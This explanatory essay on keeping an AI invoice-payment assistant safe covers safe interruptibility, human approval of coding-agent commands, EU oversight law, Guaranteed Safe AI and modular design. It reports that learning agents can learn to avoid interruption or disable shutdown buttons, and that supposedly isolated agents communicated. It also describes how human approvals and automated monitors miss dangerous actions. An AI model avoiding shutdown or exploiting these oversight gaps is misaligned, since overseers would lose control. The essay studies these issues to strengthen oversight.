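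Stopping the assistant at a bad moment can do damage. If someone cuts the power after the bank has received a payment instruction but before the monitor has marked the invoice as paid, the invoice looks unpaid when the assistant restarts, and the supplier may get the money twice. Or if a supplier bills in euros and the assistant halts after buying the euros but before sending them, the firm has bought currency it doesn't need and the supplier is still waiting to be paid.

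The developers therefore have to decide in advance where the assistant may halt. When the bookkeeper presses the button, the assistant should finish or cancel the current payment and record what remains to be done before it stops.

### Could the system learn to avoid the stop?

If a system learns while it works, interruptions can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines when a learning agent will learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Its example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Suppose a spell of sorting earns 0.6, a trip outside earns 1, and a trip cut short by rain earns nothing. Going outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors,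 which isn't what its owner wanted. Another agent might learn to disable its shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods have this property and others don't. In the example they use for their proof, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to a second place and earn 1 at every step. In the second place, an operator may force it to go back, and it earns nothing for that step. Each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier, so the choices are worth:

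- *Staying:* 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8
- *Moving, with no interruptions:* 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2
- *Moving, with interruptions at least half the time:* less than 1.75

A method called Sarsa learns from what the agent actually does next, including what the operator forces it to do. It arrives at the figure below 1.75, so the agent stays away from the place where people interrupt it. Q-learning calculates as if the agent will take the best available action next, even when the operator has just forced a different one. It arrives at 2, so the agent moves. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too if it learns from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

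The proofs require the agent to keep trying everything. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so at first the agent must sometimes ignore the button. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the agent obeys at step *t* with probability 1 − 1/ln *t*. After a million steps it would still ignore about 7 per cent of presses. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether obedience could increase faster. They also didn't know whether every learning method could be made safely interruptible, and named policy search as a doubtful case. Many of the methods that developers use to train language models are forms of policy search.

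The invoice assistant largely avoids the problem because its language models don't learn while in use. Orseau and Armstrong treat this as the easy case, in which the agent learns first and people add the interruptions afterwards. If the bookkeeper presses the button on Monday, the reader will handle Tuesday's invoices exactly as it would have otherwise, as long as it keeps no notes about the stop and nobody retrains it on records of interrupted runs. But a model that no longer learns could have picked up a tendency to resist interruption in its original training. The reader has little chance to act on such a tendency, since it has no tools and nothing in its input mentions the button, but an agent with access to a terminal would have more.

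An agent *should* take planned interruptions into account, such as a bank's nightly maintenance at 2:00 a.m., and avoid leaving work half done. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution. In a modular system, it can be one line of code that blocks new payments after 1:55 a.m.

### Two hundred payments a day

Suppose the firm grows until it makes 200 payments a day and raises its daily limit to match. If the bookkeeper spends 30 seconds approving each payment, she needs 100 minutes, about a fifth of her working day.

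She could instead review only the payments that a filter flags. If the filter flags 80 per cent of the bad payments and she catches 90 per cent of those, together they stop 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent. With two bad payments a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days, the filter misses 100, she approves 40 by mistake, and she stops the other 360.

Her workload depends mostly on false alarms. If the filter also flags 5 per cent of the good payments, she gets 11 or 12 a day, which take about six minutes at 30 seconds each. She could spend five minutes on each and still finish within an hour.

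Reviewing every payment is better than reviewing just the flagged ones only if she catches more than 72 per cent of all bad payments. She may well catch 90 per cent of the bad ones among flagged payments, where about one in seven is bad. When she reviews everything, only one in 100 is bad.

### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers who use Claude Code have been doing a similar job. By default, the program used to ask them for permission before it ran a command that might do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people answer these requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever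 the tester answered.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check using a language model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

The experiment also indicates how much a person adds to such a check. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the commands. The commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. If the bookkeeper did no better with flagged payments than these testers did with commands, the firm would stop 11 per cent of its bad payments instead of 72.

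There is reason to expect her to do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas she knows the suppliers and will have to explain a missing £4,320. The study also comes from a company that was about to make the automatic check its default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people stop paying attention when they have to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, and would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

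Figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of requests, and the August article reports 97 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate isn't proof of carelessness. But by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands without asking them, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off altogether.

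According to the study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share rose to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

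That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). These reasons don't show that people were catching dangerous actions. Watching also gets harder as turns get longer. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

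Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A firm could combine this with fixed rules for calling a person. In auto mode, Claude Code turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is there. Such a rule takes very little of a person's time, but it depends on the automatic check detecting a problem.

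### Why watching is hard, and what helps

In her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they no longer practise, and they need those skills most when the machine has failed in an unusual way. A bookkeeper who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for two years may struggle when the matching code breaks.

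A flag can also mislead the people it is meant to help. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments. People using the computer missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when the instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In the invoice firm, the bookkeeper might take the absence of a flag as a sign that a payment is fine, and would then be even less likely to catch the 20 per cent of bad payments that the filter misses.

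The evidence is mixed on whether readable reasons keep people from relying too much on an AI system. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In five experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people work through mazes with a simulated AI. They found that explanations could reduce overreliance, depending on how much effort it took to check the answer and how much people stood to gain by checking.

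This would favour explanations that the bookkeeper can check at a glance. If the assistant enlarges the part of the photograph that the reader took the amount from and shows it beside the figure £4,800, she can see the smudge. A paragraph on why £4,800 is a reasonable price for a repair takes longer to read and makes the mistake more convincing.

Reviewing whole plans may also hold people's attention better than reviewing single steps. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its single requests. The rejections show that people read the plans, but some users surely just preferred another approach, so we can't tell whether they caught the dangerous ones. For the invoice assistant, a plan might be a list of tomorrow's payments, sorted by how far each differs from the supplier's usual bill.

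The firm could measure how well this works by copying the experiment on the testers and occasionally showing the bookkeeper a false invoice that the monitor will never pay. If she catches 27 of 30, her true detection rate is probably between about 73 and 98 per cent. That range is wide, but it would at least show whether the 90 per cent in the calculation is realistic.

### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

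- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement would rule out a button that cuts the power halfway through a payment, if that leaves the accounts inconsistent. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for uses such as policing and border control.

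Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch or a time limit for catching them. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is especially weak, because someone can understand the bias and still approve her two-hundredth payment without reading it.

None of this applies yet. According to the legal analysis website Mondaq, the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities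 must comply by 2 August 2030.

The invoice assistant probably wouldn't be covered even if the firm did business in the EU, because Mondaq lists uses such as employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, but not paying suppliers. It could be covered if the owner also had it decide which customers may buy on credit.

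## What has to stay true after deployment for the guarantees to hold?

The guarantees for the invoice assistant can lapse without anyone changing a line of its code. The bank may update its software, or a fraudster may talk the bookkeeper into editing the register of payees. Every guarantee depends on assumptions about the assistant's surroundings, as a module's contract does, and different guarantees depend on different ones:

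| Assumption | How it might fail | Guarantee the firm loses | Guarantee it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register lists each supplier's real account | The bookkeeper believes an email saying that the repair company has changed banks | Money goes only to approved suppliers | At most £5,000 leaves the account each day |
| The bank behaves as its documentation says | After an update, the bank treats a resent instruction as a second payment | At most £5,000 leaves the account each day | The monitor never approves more than £5,000 a day |
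| Invoices resemble those in the test | The firm takes on suppliers abroad | The reader gets fewer than one amount in a thousand wrong | Both payment rules |
| The models are the ones the developers tested | The provider puts a new model behind the old name | Every measured error rate | Both payment rules |
| Modules exchange data only through declared interfaces | Two modules can write to a folder that nobody listed | The trace shows everything that could have influenced a payment | Both payment rules, unless the monitor's own files are within reach |

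None of these failures has to cause an error message. If the register contains the fraudster's account, the monitor simply pays.

Developers can also be wrong about which modules are separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. Developers can check what each module can actually read and write against its declared interfaces, and repeat the check after every change. Finding an undeclared channel would show that the modules aren't separate, but the check could miss one. A kernel such as seL4 provides better evidence because it comes with a proof that it enforces its access rules, though the proof covers only the kinds of channel included in its model.

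### Putting the world into the proof

To prove anything about the money that leaves the account, the developers need a description of what the bank does with the monitor's instructions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make such descriptions an explicit part of every guarantee. Their approach has three components:

- *A world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the firm, it would describe the bank, including its fees, its delays and the possibility that a reply gets lost.
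- *A safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, such as at most £5,000 leaving the account in a day.
- *A verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself. An output can come from a legible module or a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that the output is safe.

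Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The opinions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people made | Plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
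| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties | Random tests generated from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI wrote and people audited part by part | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
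| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A combination of levels 5 and 6 |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

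They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. The payment monitor reaches level 10, because its proof fits in a few paragraphs. The firm's two rules are at level 3, and so is a hand-written model of the bank if someone who knows the bank has audited it. The very good proof therefore relies on a fairly good description of the bank. If the developers used a trained simulator instead, the same proof would be about the simulator.

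The claim that the monitor never approves more than £5,000 holds whatever the bank does, so it needs no model of the bank. That puts it at level 5 on the scale for world models. The claim doesn't cover the bank balance.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI point out that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, proving that its design would work for every permitted input. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, because that also depended on the parachute, the terrain and the weather. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods and have invested heavily in safety, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

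The difficulty grows when the harm involves human bodies or minds. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that checks requests for synthetic DNA and verifies that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. That verification would need a model of how molecular structure causes disease. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one cell, chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection, noting that roughly 40 per cent of RNA is still unknown and that the model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

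Even a perfect model needs data about initial conditions. Researchers had to store 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain. A customer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser also has to check whether the machine on her bench is the one the proof describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier can require the specification to hold for all of it. The firm doesn't know whether the bank will accept an instruction, refuse it or fail to reply, so its model allows all three.

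Such caution may limit what the system can do. Suppose the assistant makes 40 payments a day and the bank can add a fee of up to £25 to each. To guarantee that no more than £5,000 leaves the account each day, the monitor has to reserve £1,000 for fees, so the assistant can pay only £4,000 of invoices even if the bank charges nothing. If the model of human behaviour included everything people might do, the monitor might have to block almost every useful action.

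The guarantee can also include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it for n steps in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the model of the bank has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong about any given payment, the firm's guarantee has about a 90 per cent chance of holding for a year of 10,000 payments. The formula is sound, but someone has to estimate the error rate, ε, and nobody has a good way to do that for a model of human biology.

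Any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least records them where others can challenge them. That is probably the best reason for a firm to write one, even if the firm never proves anything with it. But writing the beliefs down doesn't make them more accurate.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such systems are possible, accurate models must be possible too. But a verifier might not be able to use those models. A dangerous system needs only one plan that works and can choose one that relies on the most predictable parts of the world, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, where nobody could audit it.

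The approach is most convincing in bounded domains. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list needs no model of the human body, because it only has to compare letters. It would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, since whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything.

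### What became of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. In its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

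In late 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to pay a team to train special models for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to fund special ones. He had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

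ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems. Its *Safeguarded AI* page says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple (now a technical adviser) as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper now looks less likely.

The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models, and to try the tools first on cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme is a good precedent. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

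The results on physical systems are preliminary. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test them, but does not yet have a working system with a guarantee. The tools part of the programme had all its funding by May 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, but the first tests will be on software, where the critics' objection is weakest.

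She also lists as an open problem how people can tell that a proof they didn't produce applies to the system in front of them. The critics ask the same question about the synthesiser on the bench.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

The developers can't be sure that the model of the bank is right, but they can detect some of its mistakes. Each morning, a short program can compare the bank statement with the payments the monitor recorded. If the bank has taken £480 twice, the program stops further payments until a person has investigated. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checks like this and, for systems that can't simply switch off, a trustworthy backup, as in Simplex.

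The firm can also limit how long it relies on an assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. If each payment has a one in 100,000 chance of error, the guarantee has about a 99 per cent chance of holding for a month of about 830 payments. But renewal helps only if the new check would detect that the model had become wrong.

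Checking whether the invoices still resemble those in the test is harder. The reader's confidence is unreliable for this, because many machine-learning methods assign high confidence to wrong answers in new situations. One alternative is to turn each invoice into a list of numbers that describe its layout and wording, measure its distance from the nearest invoices in the test, and flag it if the distance is above a threshold.

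Suppose 200 of the firm's 10,000 invoices a year are of a new kind. The bound of 0.1 per cent allows about ten misread amounts among the other 9,800 but does not cover the 200, so in the worst case the reader gets about 210 wrong. If the detector flags 80 per cent of the new kind and the bookkeeper reads those herself, the detector misses 40 and the worst case falls to about 50. If it also flags 5 per cent of the familiar invoices, she has 650 to read in a year, or two to three each working day.

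The firm can measure the 80 per cent only on unfamiliar invoices that somebody has collected, and the figure may be much lower for a kind that nobody thought of. A detector that checks layout and wording will also miss some changes. If a supplier starts printing the pre-tax total where the full amount used to be, the new invoices may look just like the old ones.

Random audits can catch such changes, but slowly. Suppose the reader's error rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and the bookkeeper checks ten invoices a day. She needs about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. That takes 30 working days, during which the reader handles 1,200 invoices and misreads about 12. Even at the old error rate, she would have a 26 per cent chance of finding a mistake among the 300, so a single mistake doesn't prove that anything has changed.

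The firm should expect the invoices to change, partly because of the assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then behave more aggressively around them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record less reliable. Fraudsters may likewise adapt their invoices once they learn that no person reads them.

Another AI system could watch for problems that no rule covers. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, founded the non-profit LawZero to build such a system, called Scientist AI, which would monitor AI agents and set limits on them. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* covers LawZero's latest funding (the figure is in Canadian dollars). If the firm used such a monitor, it would also have to check the monitor's assumed error rate.

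### Replacing a model

Sooner or later the provider will withdraw the language model behind the reader. The contracts and the proofs about ordinary code survive the change, but the developers have to establish everything they measured again:

- the reader's error rate, and how often it makes the same mistakes as a second reader
- the results of attempts to bring out unwanted abilities
- the share of unfamiliar invoices that the detector catches, if it uses the model's internal numbers
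- the share of mistakes that the bookkeeper catches, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to see

The developers also have to retest any learned module that receives the reader's output, such as the query writer, because the new reader may produce kinds of mismatch that the module has not processed before.

They can save some of this work by running both readers on the same invoices. Whenever the new reader is wrong, either the old reader was wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore,

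new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

If the old and new readers agree on all 3,000 randomly chosen new invoices, their rate of disagreement is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Together with the old reader's error bound of 0.1 per cent, this puts the new reader's error rate below 0.2 per cent with at least 90 per cent confidence, and nobody has to look up the right amounts. If the readers disagree on 12 invoices, the bookkeeper has to examine only those 12. The comparison works only while the old model is available and its bound still applies, so the developers should do it before the provider's deadline.

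Dalrymple and colleagues see such repeated costs as a reason to prefer proofs. A developer has to pay for thorough testing of every new system and may be tempted to do less of it, while a good specification and a good verifier can work for many systems. The firm's monitor is a small example, since it can stay the same each time the reader changes.

Small updates need the same care as large ones. In 2024, a badly formatted data update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world, disrupting transport and financial markets. For the firm, a similarly small update might be a new entry in the register or one reworded line in the reader's prompt.

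### Who answers for each assumption?

A safety case can record what the firm is assuming, why it believes each assumption, and who has to act if one fails. For the invoice assistant, that part of the case might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Action if the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register is honest | A call to the supplier's old number before any change of account | Accountant | Stop payments to that supplier |
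| The bank behaves as documented | A daily comparison with the bank statement | Developers | Stop all payments |
| The invoices are familiar | The detector's flags and ten audits a day | Bookkeeper | Have a person read the affected invoices |
| The models are unchanged | The version recorded in each trace, and a nightly rerun of fixed test invoices | Developers | Restore the old version or read invoices by hand |
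| There are no undeclared channels | A check of every module's access after each change | Outside security tester | Remove the access and treat earlier traces as incomplete |

Without the column of owners, the bookkeeper and the developers might each assume that the other was watching for new kinds of invoice. Listing the actions in advance means that nobody has to argue on a busy afternoon about whether to stop payments.

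In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call such arguments "assurance cases". (AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts things into classes.) An organisation makes limited claims about a system, supports each with specified evidence, and can also name the people who make, challenge, judge and revise those claims.

The evidence has to come from the system as people will use it. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A provider that cites another customer's results as evidence for the firm's invoice reader would be making the same kind of argument.

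An owner may also change an assumption because the evidence is inconvenient. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could seriously damage the bank. In response, the risk department changed core assumptions in its model. Interest rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the change. Someone other than the owner therefore needs to challenge the case. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions may only make the process look rigorous. In experiments, people merely assigned to play devil's advocate had limited effect.

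### Safety of the whole organisation

Kroll and colleagues go further and argue, drawing on decades of research into disasters, that safety belongs to the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and technology. The Chernobyl disaster arose from the way parts that worked as designed affected each other, in an organisation under constant pressure to produce. Investigators didn't trace it to the failure of any single component, and the operators insisted that they had followed procedure. Kroll and colleagues conclude that verifying each component is necessary but not sufficient.

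The same could happen in the invoice firm. Suppose the owner rewards the bookkeeper for paying suppliers quickly. The bookkeeper starts to skip the calls about changed bank details, because they take time and the details have always been right. The developers notice fewer held payments and conclude that the assistant is working well. Every module still meets its contract, but without the calls there is no longer any evidence for the assumption about the register.

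This is a strong argument against treating proofs and test scores as the whole of safety, but it gives the firm little help in judging its own safety. Past disasters show which conditions preceded them, but not how often organisations with the same conditions avoided disaster. Kroll and colleagues also say that an organisation can't simply install a safety culture. The proof about the payment monitor may cover only a small part of the problem, but it still holds for that part when everyone is rushed.

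### Misuse

The assumptions so far cover accidents, changes and deception by outsiders, but not misuse, which Conjecture didn't claim its design would solve. If the firm's accountant registers her own company as a supplier and creates matching purchase orders, the assistant will read her invoices correctly and pay them within the limit, so every guarantee about the software will hold even though she is stealing from the firm.

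Readable code can help her if she is allowed to edit it. She could raise the limit from £5,000 to £50,000 by adding one zero, whereas she would find it harder to predict how a change would affect an end-to-end model. But the extra zero is also easier for someone else to spot. The firm can require two people to approve changes to the code, the register and the purchase orders, which protects it unless both are dishonest.

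Developers can also use the word "misuse" to avoid blame. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that leave the difficult decisions to operators and then attribute bad outcomes to misuse or a failure to follow procedure. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. If the bookkeeper approves the £4,800 payment after 199 correct ones, the design made that error likely, and calling it misuse would be unfair.

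None of these precautions restrains someone who controls the whole system. A specification protects people only from what its author wanted to prevent, and a fraudster can write one that permits fraud. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable, and they acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them everywhere. A criminal who can download a capable model doesn't need to break into the firm's assistant, because he can build his own without a payment monitor.

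## How much capability does a modular design give up?

Criminals might prefer an assistant without a payment monitor, and so might ordinary firms and laboratories if the legible version does less work or arrives years later. Several readers of Conjecture's February 2023 post thought that this would make the proposal fail.

### The objection from history

One reader wrote that CoEm looked like the AI people tried to build before deep learning, which failed "until they decided to switch to Magic". There are many examples of that switch. In 2016, Google began to replace a translation system made of separately built parts with a single trained network, and the translations improved. Another example is in Conjecture's own post, which compares AlphaZero with Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that needed a lot of special-purpose human work and was far weaker.

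The chess example is only partial evidence against modular design, because the winning system, AlphaZero, kept a readable part. It combines a trained network, which judges positions, with ordinary code, written by people, that searches through possible moves. Reading that code doesn't reveal why the network rates a position highly. A weaker system can also be good enough for its purpose, as Deep Blue was when it beat the world champion in 1997.

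A second reader thought Conjecture would have had to start much earlier to get within even five years of the best AI. Someone replied that in the race to sequence the human genome, a rival team using a different technique started almost seven years after the first project and finished at about the same time. But that example supports only a latecomer with a faster method, and Conjecture called its own method a "slower path".

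The first reader also argued that it isn't enough for a legible system to become competitive eventually. On this view, the gap between AI capable enough to help researchers make AI safe and AI capable enough to be very dangerous is probably small. If an opaque system reaches the useful level first, its developers will probably cross that gap before CoEm catches up.

### Conjecture's answers

Conjecture accepted that it would be slower. Its roadmap assumes that people will choose not to go straight for superintelligence, and refers readers to *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan from ControlAI, for how governments might ensure this. If governments succeeded, a legible system would have to compete only with other limited systems.

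Conjecture also expected understanding to make systems more useful. In most engineering, people can't build far beyond what they understand before things start to break, so better understanding leads to better products. Ordinary software that nobody understands, for example, becomes too tangled to extend. Conjecture concedes in its roadmap that AI has no such natural limit, because developers can get new abilities by adding data and computing power, without any new understanding. So even on Conjecture's account, nothing technical would force the developers of opaque systems to stop.

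A reader of the roadmap objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, and might do so with CoEm too. Leahy replied that anyone who did that would no longer be following the approach, and that the choice to build illegible systems is political. The reader thought this was a bad place to rely on governance, because the boundary is fuzzy and the incentive to cross it is huge. That seems right, since inspectors can measure how much computing power a developer uses but would struggle to tell when a growing library of skills stopped being legible.

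The same reader summarised the early phases of the roadmap as patching together calls to language models, and said this wouldn't scale to hard problems by itself. Leahy called the summary pretty good overall, but saw language models as a stand-in for any store of learned patterns. He knew of no theory that predicts which problems a given set of programs and networks can solve, and he didn't expect one soon. In practice, he favoured using as much code as possible and putting bounds on the rest. If he is right, nobody can calculate in advance how much capability a legible design gives up.

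On safety, Leahy replied that CoEm makes the problems of very capable AI irrelevant rather than solving them. If developers can't ensure that a system will behave properly, they can instead build one they can vouch for and improve it from there. He thought this would make it easier to tell capability failures, where a system can't do the task, from alignment failures, where it can but does something its makers didn't want.

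In the invoice assistant, for example, the reader module receives one invoice at a time, so the developers could test it on hundreds of smudged amounts from different suppliers. If it misreads amounts too high about as often as too low for every supplier, it probably just reads smudges badly. If the errors always favour one supplier, the developers should look for another cause. They could run the same test on an end-to-end assistant, but they would have to rule out many more possible influences.

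The reader wasn't satisfied, and worried that Conjecture could make steady progress on legible, low-level abilities without getting closer to the systems that matter. Leahy told another commenter that CoEm was an agenda for staying below AGI, not building it. That again leaves the competitive question to governments.

### When agents share the work

Experiments can test whether dividing up a task makes a system worse at it, which is one part of the objection. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (eight for two of the tasks), which gave 260 combinations of model, task and design. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same, so that a team couldn't do better just by using more computation.

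There were four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers together without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator divided up the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated with each other. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents. These are the approximate average success rates for a single agent and the first two kinds of team:

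| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read news about a company while a second reads its official filings and a third studies its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks in turn and made little progress on any of them.

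In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe, another check the materials and a third build the wall. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the materials. The team used up its budget on messages about a task that needed three steps. On the Minecraft tasks, all four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

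Despite these large differences, using a team lowered performance by an average of only 0.3 per cent over all the tasks and designs. Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make things worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks of some kind. The rule fits most of their data, but once they allowed for results from the same benchmark being alike, they treated the statistical term behind it as suggestive rather than confirmed. If the rule holds, teams will be worth using on fewer and fewer tasks as models improve. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so many of today's single agents are probably past that threshold already.

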